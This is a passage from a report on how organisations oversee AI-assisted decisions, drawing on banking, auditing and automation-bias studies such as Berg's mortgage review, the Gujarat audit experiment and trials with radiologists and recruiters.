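This is normalisation, and it can also happen with a number in a quarterly report. Suppose 2.0% of the lender's 30,000 decisions each quarter are wrong. Its operations staff raise an alarm only if the error rate rises by more than 5% of the previous quarter's level, so they accept a rise from 2.0% to 2.1%. If the rate rises by exactly 5% every quarter, they never raise the alarm. With a fixed ceiling of 2.2%, they would raise it after the second increase.

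| Quarters since the start | Error rate | Wrong decisions in the quarter | Compared with last quarter | Compared with a fixed 2.2% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 600 | – | Within limit |
| 1 | 2.1% | 630 | Within limit | Within limit |
| 2 | 2.205% | About 660 | Within limit | Breach |
| 4 | 2.43% | About 730 | Within limit | Breach |
| 8 | 2.95% | About 890 | Within limit | Breach |

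After two years, the lender makes nearly 50% more wrong decisions than it did at the start, although every report correctly recorded the change as within tolerance. Nobody has lied or broken a rule. This can happen without automation bias, which experiments have studied in individual decision-makers, because staff could check every output carefully and still compare the error rate with the wrong baseline.

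Fixed ceilings can cause false alarms. If reviewers estimate the error rate from 1,000 files and the true rate stays at 2.0%, chance alone will push the estimate above a 2.2% ceiling more than a quarter of the time, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Sampling 10,000 files reduces this to about 7% of the time. Another option, which requires reviewing fewer files, is to draw a second sample only when the first breaches the ceiling.

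Sometimes the ceiling should change, for instance when the lender starts accepting self-employed applicants with more complicated finances. Policy staff can then raise it openly and record the date and the reason. If the people who measure the error rate can also change the ceiling, they could move it a little each quarter without noticing how far it has gone.

Separate reviewers don't prevent this drift on their own. NASA had formal reviews before each flight, but a reviewer who judges each result against the last accepted one will drift along with everyone else. Assurance staff need to check against the standard that the organisation first approved. Organisations that use AI have an advantage over NASA because they make thousands of decisions and can measure a slow rise in errors. But a wrongful refusal is much less visible than an explosion, so the drift could go on for longer.

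### Refusals that leave no trace

When a borrower defaults, the lender records a loss. But it sees repayment only from the applicants it approved, so it can't tell a wrongful refusal from a correct one. An employer has the same problem, since it never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

This pushes the cut-off upwards. Suppose borrowers scoring 600 to 619 have a bad quarter and the policy staff raise the cut-off to 620. If the bad quarter was chance and the true default rate in that band is 5%, the lender gives up $34,000 a month and turns away 380 people who would have repaid. It also stops collecting repayment data on that band, so it can never discover the mistake from its own records.

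Reviewers therefore have to look for evidence. One way is to approve a random tenth of the applicants who score 580 to 599, or 40 people a month. If 10% of them default, as the lender believes, it loses $5,200 a month on the test. If only 5% default, it makes $3,400 a month and learns that it could earn $34,000 a month from the whole band. A default can hurt the borrower too, so it makes sense to keep such tests small and close to the cut-off.

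Besides rechecking the inputs for a sample of refusals, reviewers could buy later credit bureau records to see whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. This second check would miss applicants who couldn't get a loan anywhere, and a faulty model may hurt them most.

Hidden refusals are a good reason to appoint someone like one of Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates. Evidence for raising the cut-off appears in the accounts without anyone searching for it, but collecting evidence for lowering it takes work and may cost money. Managers whose bonuses depend on low defaults have little reason to collect it, so someone else should have that job.

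### The case against

Most criticism of divided roles comes from banking, where the three lines model is widespread. After the financial crisis and a series of scandals, the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) concluded that the model appeared to have promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that responsibilities had blurred, that risk, compliance and audit officers lacked the status to challenge front-line staff, and that much of the system had become box-ticking.

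The commission was especially harsh about diffused responsibility. Senior bankers who couldn't claim ignorance said that everyone had been party to the decision, which the commission called the "*Murder on the Orient Express* defence". In the same way, if operations, policy and assurance staff all signed off on a bad model, each can blame the other two.

This is a serious objection, but the commission didn't propose merging the roles. It wanted banks to assign each key responsibility to a named senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work. It also wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board and more protection for their independence. The lender could follow this by making one named person responsible for the cut-off, another for the accuracy of the data and a third for the review. Having them sign jointly for all three would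 be worse than having no one sign, because it would give the appearance of accountability without making any one person responsible.

Splitting roles can also leave some tasks with no one responsible for them. Turner (2022), a compliance consultant, argues in the review *Three lines of defence* that the model often leads to the disputes over responsibility that it was meant to prevent. When the OCC fined Citigroup $400 million, one problem it identified was a lack of clearly defined roles and responsibilities. Turner also cites a survey of 113 compliance, risk and audit executives, in which 61% were only "somewhat confident" and 15% were not confident that their organisation could match each risk, requirement and control to a specific person or role.

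At the lender, operations staff might think a missing credit limit is the credit bureau's problem, while policy staff think it belongs to operations. Merging the roles would settle who is responsible, but one overworked person could still overlook the missing field. A better remedy is to give each task a single owner and follow a few faulty applications through the process to see who deals with them.

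Separating roles can also keep people from sharing knowledge. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), an industry review, lists siloed knowledge, disputed accountabilities and excessive duplication among the difficulties the three lines model has contributed to. According to AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, Vaughan identified knowledge scattered among silos, and secrecy within them, as one of the general causes of the Challenger disaster. The case therefore supports having an independent standard, but it is also a reason not to divide an organisation too sharply. The lender can largely avoid this problem by dividing authority but sharing information, so that all three roles can see the same raw files but only one can change the cut-off.

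Reviewers may not know enough to challenge the people whose work they review. Arndorfer and Minto (2015) point out in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* that banks pay front-line staff considerably more than the people who oversee them, and that front-line staff are more experienced. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, held unauthorised positions for more than a year. Control departments noticed irregularities and inquired several times, but nobody challenged Kerviel's untruthful answers forcefully enough.

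This is the reviewer who leaves 70 errors instead of 40. More expertise would have helped, but so would a rule that reviewers must confirm an explanation with someone other than the person who gave it. That rule is especially useful with AI systems, because few reviewers will understand the model as well as its developers do. Reviewers can still compare an applicant's stated income with a payslip without knowing how a neural network works.

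Expert assurance can also fail if the findings arrive late. Arndorfer and Minto describe how internal auditors at UBS, a Swiss bank, found weak controls at a trading desk for US mortgage derivatives. The auditors took months to finalise their report, and the delay proved critical. An assurance team should be able to send an urgent finding to someone who can stop the model before the full report is ready.

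Splitting the roles also costs money, and small organisations may find the cost harder to justify. Suppose a reviewer costs $120,000 a year and catches 60% of wrong decisions. At a small lender with 100 wrong decisions a year, the reviewer catches 60, so each catch must save at least $2,000 on average to cover the cost. At a lender with 1,000 wrong decisions, each catch has to save only $200. Turner notes that smaller or newer firms may not have the staff for three separate lines. According to *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, large banks say the three-line model has needed near-constant revision and that placing risk controllers in front-line units has been costly.

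A small organisation can get part of the benefit for much less. It could hire an outsider for a few days a year to check a random sample of files, or swap reviewers with a similar organisation. It could also write down a fixed error ceiling, which costs almost nothing. A full-time assurance team makes sense only when the organisation makes many decisions or each mistake does a lot of harm. The harm should include what wrongly refused applicants lose, which doesn't show up in the lender's accounts.

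Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, describe the model's effectiveness as untested, note that firms' controls receive little external validation, and ask whether the model gives a false sense of security. Staff who know that someone else will check their work may become less careful. In the worked example, if the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the lender still benefits unless carelessness raises the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 250. If the reviewer accepts the operations staff's account half the time and so catches only 30%, a rise to 143 cancels the benefit.

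Some failures would happen under almost any internal split of roles. At the US bank Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge. Turner reports that the bank fired over 5,300 people in connection with these practices, and had also fired some who reported the misconduct. An investigation commissioned by the board blamed the sales culture, the autonomy of the division's leaders and their unwillingness to question a successful sales model. When everyone in a company depends on the same executives, people in all three roles may have the same reason to keep quiet. In such a company, regulators and other outsiders are a more promising check than a fourth internal team.

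### Predictions that can be tested

Hiriart and colleagues expect separate monitors to be most worthwhile where inspections are cheap and routine, as in transport, or where precautions are expensive, as in nuclear power. They also expect separation to lead to more investigations and higher regulatory budgets. Many AI systems keep logs that reviewers can search cheaply, so by this reasoning a separate review of past AI decisions should often be worth its cost.

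Their model implies no gain from separation when monitors are honest, so a study that found no benefit could mean either that the theory is wrong or that the staff were honest. A better study would compare reviewers who have a lot to gain from leniency with reviewers who don't. For example, separation should help more at a bank where validators often move to better-paid jobs in the units whose models they validate than at one where they rarely do.

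The argument about advocates is easier to test. An organisation could put known errors into a set of files and pay some reviewers a flat fee and others for each confirmed error, keeping the average cost the same. If opposed incentives work, the reviewers paid per error should find more real errors without raising many more false alarms. To test whether fresh evidence matters, half the reviewers could read the operations staff's explanation before opening a file and the other half only afterwards. Field studies in banking and auditing have measured related effects of using separate reviewers.

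The lender could also test whether review makes staff careless. It could randomly choose some applications for review, tell its operations staff which ones a reviewer will check and that nobody will check the others, then compare the error rates in the two groups before any corrections.

Good records are enough to test for normalisation, without an experiment. For each limit on a model's use, someone could compare today's value with the one the organisation first approved and read the reasons for every change. If a limit moved in both directions for recorded reasons, the organisation was probably just responding to events. Eight small moves in the same direction, each justified only by the previous value, would be strong evidence of drift.

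## Field evidence on separate reviewers in banking and auditing

At a large European bank, risky mortgages defaulted less than half as often when a separate risk manager had to approve them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors filed far fewer false pollution reports once the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. But when US rules required banks to set up risk committees and appoint chief risk officers, researchers found no sign that this made the banks safer. All of this evidence predates the use of language models in organisations' decisions, so how far it applies to such decisions depends on why the reviewers made a difference.

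### Risk managers and risky mortgages

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) analysed about 75,000 mortgage applications that a European bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer entered the applicant's finances and the details of the home, and software calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and the size of the loan as a share of the home's value. If the combination of the two was low enough, the loan officer could approve the loan alone. Riskier applications also needed a risk manager's approval, and the software rejected the very worst, less than 1% of the total.

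The bank paid loan officers by the volume of loans they made and risk managers a fixed salary. When too many loans defaulted, people at the bank blamed risk management. The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They judged each case from electronic copies of the documents and from calls and emails with the loan officer. They usually answered within two days and approved about 80% of the applications they saw.

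Risk managers saw only the riskier applications. Within two years, 3.18% of the loans they had approved defaulted, compared with 2.81% of those that loan officers approved alone. This difference doesn't show that the risk managers were ineffective, because a fair test has to compare similar applicants.

From May 2009, for loans of 90–100% of the home's value, the bank let loan officers approve applicants rated 5 without a risk manager but required one for applicants rated 6. Applicants just either side of such a cutoff differ little, so a sudden change in defaults there probably comes from the risk manager's review. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if nothing else changes at the cutoff, and Berg confirmed with the bank's staff that they did not also use the cutoff to set prices or for other purposes.

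| Share of these loans that defaulted within two years | Rating 5 | Rating 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2009, no review at either rating | 9.36% | 14.15% |
| From May 2009, review at rating 6 only | 4.36% | 2.54% |

Before the change, borrowers rated 6 defaulted about 1.5 times as often as those rated 5. If that ratio had held, about 6.6% of borrowers rated 6 would have defaulted afterwards, but only 2.54% did, which is 61% lower. Berg's own estimates, which adjust for factors such as the borrower's age and the size of the loan, are similar. One compares borrowers on either side of the cutoff for review and finds a reduction of about two-thirds. The other compares the change in defaults among applications that newly needed review with the change among those the new rule did not affect, and finds a reduction of nearly 60%.

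Loan officers could have biased the comparison by moving weak applicants from 6 to 5 to avoid a review. That would have put the worst cases in the unreviewed group and made the risk managers look more effective than they were. Berg therefore sorted the applications by the figures officers first entered. The estimated reduction shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, although the smaller figure is less statistically certain.

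Berg also describes a few decisions in which risk managers corrected bad data or used facts that were not part of the rating. One rejected an application because the applicant's rent from another flat appeared twice and included money for utilities and heating, the same kind of mistake as the missing credit limit at the invented lender. Another approved a couple on fixed-term contracts after asking for their CVs, which showed top grades and internships at well-known firms.

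Most of the applicants refused after review would not have defaulted within two years. If the bank halves a default rate of 5% by refusing a fifth of applications, 15% of the refused applicants would have defaulted in that time and 85% would not. Berg gives the same 15% figure for rejected loans. Refusing these applicants still made financial sense. The bank expected to recover about 69% of the money when such a loan defaulted, so it would have lost roughly 2.3% a year on them, more than its margin of about 1%.

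### Different incentives or more knowledge

Berg attributes the result to incentives. In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg compared the risk manager to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. Berg wrote that the devil's advocate "Doesn't know more, but different incentives". This explanation fits the theory of opposed advocates. The risk managers knew less than the loan officers in one respect, since they never met the applicants.

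Berg tested two other explanations. If risk managers helped because they had more experience, they should have made the most difference to inexperienced loan officers, but the effect was about the same for experienced ones. If loan officers were soft on long-standing customers, review should have mattered more for those customers, and it did not. Neither test is very strong. The estimate for experience is so imprecise that review could have been twice as effective for one group as for the other.

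The bigger problem is that the bank had no reviewers paid by volume for comparison. Each risky application got a second reader who also had different incentives and the power to refuse. A second reader who wanted the loan to go through might also have noticed the double rent. Some of the effect could have come before the review, if loan officers stopped submitting weak applications because they expected a refusal. Incentives are a good explanation for Berg's result, but the study can't show how much of it they account for.

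Berg cites other research that is more directly relevant. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) studied a bank that rotated its loan officers. Officers who had dealt with a borrower for years were reluctant to report bad news because it reflected badly on their earlier decisions, and rotation reduced this problem. A new officer can therefore report more honestly without being more skilled. However, Brown and colleagues (2013) found that loan officers responded to internal controls by inflating their subjective assessments of borrowers, so review may itself worsen the information reviewers receive.

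The mortgage bank separated the person who proposed a loan from a person who could refuse it. The risk managers acted before the decision and took part in it, so their role was not quite assurance as defined here. The result should apply best to AI systems whose risky cases a person can check against documents before anyone acts on them. The bank sent only 11% of applications to its risk managers, so Berg's study is poor evidence that review works when a reviewer has two minutes for every AI output.

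### How loan officers got around a fixed formula

Letting a formula decide is another way to deal with biased loan officers, but it can fail when the officers control the inputs. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examined almost a quarter of a million loan applications at a major European bank. The bank rated applicants using only hard information, meaning facts that someone could in principle verify, such as income and debts. According to the study's 2013 version, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the inputs and ask for a new rating as often as they liked.

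Officers had good reasons to try again. They earned a fee for each loan, their bonus could reach 25% of their fixed salary, and they lost nothing if the borrower defaulted. The bank also ranked them against each other at least once a week. In January 2009 the bank tightened its cut-off rating from 14 to 11, on a scale from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), but left the officers' sales targets unchanged, so they had to find the same amount of business among fewer eligible customers.

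On 4 May 2009, an officer rated the same application for a €4,000 loan five times in 13 minutes:

| Time | Monthly income entered | Debts entered | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:14:28 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:15:00 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passed, but the officer rejected it |
| 4:15:31 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
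| 4:16:23 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Accepted |

The officer seems to have been looking for a number that would pass, since it is hard to think of an honest reason for changing the debts from €10,000 to €19,000 and back again in 83 seconds.

The bank's official records kept only the last attempt, so this application would have looked ordinary. But one risk management system had saved all 442,255 attempts. Loan officers generally did not know this, and the bank's risk staff had rarely used the data.

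Berg and colleagues used this log to compare the number of attempts near the cut-off. After January 2009, officers averaged 1.93 attempts when the first rating was 11, which passed, and 2.76 when it was 12, which just failed. Before January, when a 12 still passed, they averaged only 1.93 attempts at that rating too. The increase after a 12 became a failing rating would be unlikely if officers were only correcting typing errors.

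Defaults are further evidence of manipulation. If the changes were honest corrections, loans with the same final rating should default equally often, however many attempts they took. But among loans that just passed with an 11 after the change, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, against 7.8% of the rest. At a rating of 9, comfortably above the cut-off, the two groups defaulted at almost the same rate. Quick changes predicted more defaults than slow ones. Lowering an applicant's debts or costs also predicted more defaults than raising income or assets, probably because an officer can leave out a debt but needs documents to add income.

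About 16% of the applications that failed on the first attempt passed on the last. Some of the changes between attempts were probably honest, so the figure does not measure fraud. The published version of the study estimates that the officers' incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. For a bank with €1 billion of equity, that would be €15 million less profit a year.

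Incentives can also make a model less accurate. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, studied loan officers whom a bank rewarded for bringing in new loans. Defaults rose by 24% although the approved loans looked no riskier on paper, and the bank's default model lost its predictive power. The officers had given more weight to hard information and overlooked unfavourable soft information, such as doubts about a borrower that a form doesn't record. A validation done before the new incentives would therefore have overstated the model's accuracy under them.

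In the study of repeated ratings, the bank had taken the lending decision away from loan officers but left them in charge of the data. It checked a random sample of documents later rather than each loan before granting it. According to the *Review of Finance*'s summary of the study, banks must either remove the skewed incentives or have robust ways to detect false data.

This finding applies well to current AI, because an employee may not even need to enter false data. A language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it recommends approving a weak application on 20% of runs. The chance of at least one approval in five runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so an employee who is paid by volume can run it five times and keep the answer they like. The organisation can catch this only if it saves every run, including the prompt, and someone outside the operations role reviews them.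 The European bank saved its runs but did not have anyone outside operations review them.

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini, 2015) reports a randomised trial at a bank that lent to small businesses. Giving credit scores to the bank's loan committees made them more productive and the lending more profitable, and managers had to get involved less often. Committee members also put in more effort when they merely expected a score. This is some evidence against the worry that people become careless when they know another opinion is coming, although a score is not the same as a reviewer.

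### Auditors in Gujarat

The clearest experiment on independent assurance comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit. Normally each plant hires and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors already had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

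These safeguards did not work well. Plants paid about $480 for an audit at the exchange rate of the time, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under a new system for two years. It changed nearly everything about the auditor's position:

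| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Source of pay | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | A negotiated price, about $480 on average | A flat $900 in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay depended on how closely readings matched the repeat measurements |

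In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. The average stayed at $900. The researchers also applied the formula to the first year's readings to show auditors how it would be used to measure accuracy.

In the repeat measurements under the usual system, about 44 of every 100 readings broke the legal limit, but auditors reported only about 15, passing roughly two-thirds of the violations. For fine particles, an air pollutant, 73% of the reported readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about 5.

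Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not due to more honest auditors. This is better evidence that incentives matter than Berg's comparison of two different groups of staff, because the auditors' knowledge and skill were the same under both systems.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. A fall of that size in biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the difference look larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme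 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was only just statistically significant.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many were still over the limit afterwards. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so they risked the most from an accurate report.

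The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some to fail alone. For example, a plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if the fee is fixed, and a randomly assigned auditor will skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus mattered, because reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But everyone under the new system got the bonus at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise.

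Duflo and colleagues cite studies of credit rating agencies that reached similar conclusions. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

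Unlike the mortgage bank study, the Gujarat experiment tested assurance in the strict sense. Under the new system, the people being audited no longer chose or paid their auditors, and someone else checked the auditors' work. The closest case in AI is a supplier that pays an outside firm to audit its model. The supplier's customers could instead contribute to a common fund, have a neutral body pick the auditor and pay a second firm to repeat some of the tests. At the invented lender, a cheaper version would be to stop the head of credit risk from choosing the validator or setting the validator's bonus.

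How well this works for AI could depend on two conditions. First, a second person must be able to repeat the measurement. Wrongful refusals often leave nothing to measure, and reviewers can rerun an AI system only if someone saved its configuration. Second, someone has to act on the findings. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had the utilities cut off at about one in ten of the plants. An honest audit would probably change much less if it went to a board with no interest in it.

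### Risk committees and chief risk officers

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act and the rules under it required US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Banks with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) tested whether these requirements made banks safer. They compared banks that had to add a committee or an officer with banks that already had one. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

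Risk fell in both groups after the law, but it fell no more at banks that had to add a committee. A separate comparison of banks just above and below the $10 billion threshold also found no effect. Banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer ended up with higher risk than the comparison group, by about 23% of the typical level.

That last result is weak because only four banks had to appoint a chief risk officer, and the effect disappeared when the researchers excluded the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. Risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had these posts, so it had further to fall afterwards. The committee result comes from 14 banks, which is enough to rule out a large improvement but probably not a modest one.

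Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reached a much more favourable conclusion by measuring how strong the oversight was. Their index covered the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was among its five best-paid executives and earned more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the directors who oversaw risk had banking experience and met often.

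Between 2000 and 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in this index of the strength of banks' risk functions was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk, the risk of very large losses. Banks that scored high in 2006 also had less exposure to risky mortgage securities and fewer bad loans during the crisis. The 2012 version of the study finds that, from 1995 to 2010, banks with stronger risk functions had higher returns on assets as well as lower tail risk.

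Ellul and Yerramilli point out the main problem with this correlation, which is that a cautious bank may take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well, without one causing the other. They partly address this by comparing each bank with itself over time and using its past risk to help predict its current risk. But if a new chief executive sold risky assets and promoted the risk officer in the same year, the index would rise and risk would fall even if the risk officer did nothing.

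The two studies measured different things, so they don't really contradict each other. Ellul and Yerramilli counted several related posts as chief risk officers, so by 2008 every bank in their sample had one, and the differences they measured were mostly in status and expertise. The Cleveland study measured whether a bank had the post or committee at all. The title alone may well do little and real authority more, and real authority is also what bank supervisors mean by effective challenge. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have created the posts without giving them any power.

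They also cite earlier studies with mixed results. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that shares did better in 2007 and 2008 at banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board, while having a risk committee made no difference. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to moral licensing, in which people feel freer to take risks because they have done something responsible.

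Both US studies separated oversight by directors and senior executives from the running of the business. They are a reason to expect little from a rule that only requires an AI committee or a chief AI officer.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Berg looked at the loans risk managers had reviewed, and Duflo and colleagues looked at the readings auditors had taken. The US studies looked mainly at the share prices of whole banks, which also respond to interest rates and the economy.

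An effect as large as Berg's could easily fail to show up in a share price. Risk managers had approved only about 8% of the mortgages the bank granted. Halving the default rate on those would lower the rate for all the bank's mortgages only from about 3.1% to 2.8%. We therefore can't tell from the Cleveland study whether reviewing individual cases works.

The reviewers also had different jobs. Risk managers read documents and could refuse a loan, and the auditors in Gujarat took physical measurements for a regulator that could shut a plant down. A board committee that meets once a quarter mostly sees summaries prepared by managers. Those summaries are unlikely to reveal that staff are changing the debts on application forms. For a company that wants to catch AI errors, a few reviewers with access to the raw files are probably a better first investment than a new committee.

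Such a company could both copy and test the mortgage bank's rule by sending every case beyond a fixed cutoff score to a reviewer on a fixed salary, then comparing outcomes just either side of the cutoff. It would need to save each case's first score, because staff might learn to change scores to get weak cases across the cutoff. Berg's main estimate used about 4,000 loans close to the cutoff, so a small organisation might need several years to collect enough cases for a clear answer.

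## How decision-makers come to follow a model

Most people who act on a model's output are decision-makers such as recruiters, doctors, loan officers and social workers, not separate reviewers. They see a recommendation and then decide for themselves. In experiments, they have followed wrong advice in between a few per cent and well over half of cases. Child-welfare records from one US county are more encouraging, since call screeners there overrode faulty scores more often than sound ones. But people have good reasons to agree with an accurate model, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether anyone is still checking its output.

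### Biased advice in hiring and lending

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people to interview. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. In one extreme version, it recommended every white candidate and nobody else for well-paid jobs, and did the opposite for low-paid ones. Without AI, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. With a biased AI, they favoured whichever group it favoured, up to 90% of the time.

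The researchers had matched the CVs for quality, so someone who checked a single choice would have found no error. The bias appeared only across many choices, so a reviewer of past decisions could see it, but a recruiter with one vacancy probably couldn't. Wilson and colleagues found that the AI could sway participants even when they thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 professionals working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if they chose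 someone who had done well.

Some participants worked without AI. Others saw grades from either a "generic" model that used gender and nationality or a "fair" model that ignored both. The generic models misclassified about 8–9% of applicants and the fair ones about 16%. The true error rates may be higher because the researchers had no separate test data. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

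Participants followed both models equally, so the warning made no visible difference. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians, so human oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair model, which had been changed before anyone used it, reduced the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

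Yet even when the model graded one applicant two points higher, these people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a model's advice, rather than automation bias. The model's weak influence on each choice was still enough to turn the overall results against women. A manager who looked only at override rates would have seen staff rejecting almost half of the model's clear recommendations, and might have concluded that oversight was working.

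In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the model. People in the policy role should decide how much accuracy to give up for equal treatment, but nobody had decided this for the participants in the experiment.

### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Training in AI does not seem to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations. The other half got recommendations in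 which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

Physicians with the original advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice had errors planted in three cases. If the errors affected only those three cases, physicians were right in about 62% of them, so they caught many of the errors. The size of the harm is unclear because the trial had no group without AI. Part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below it, while correct advice helped them greatly.

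An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
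|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Trained radiologists are very unlikely to rate only a fifth of mammograms correctly on their own, so the wrong suggestions probably caused most of the errors. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong.

Other studies find much less deference. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI improved participants' performance overall, and the purest form of automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets had no similar advantage in accepting correct advice.

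The setting explains some of these differences. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did their own kind of work, as they did in all four studies that found none. The mammogram study is an exception, but no patients were waiting for its results. Its AI was wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than most organisations would tolerate, so its figures can't predict how many errors a working clinic would miss.

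### Does better AI make people check less?

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested whether people pay less attention when the AI is more accurate. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each screened 44 applications for a job that needed strong mathematics. The applications came from real people whose maths scores were on record, so each decision had a right answer. Some recruiters had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, some had one that was right about 75% of the time, and some had no AI. Another group had a near-perfect AI as a benchmark. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and their first 12 applications were practice.

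| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI took longer over each application, but the one-percentage-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance. They did better on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident they were, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 retrospective from the HBS AI Institute, overstates the results by calling them "clear and striking" and reporting that these recruiters outperformed the others.

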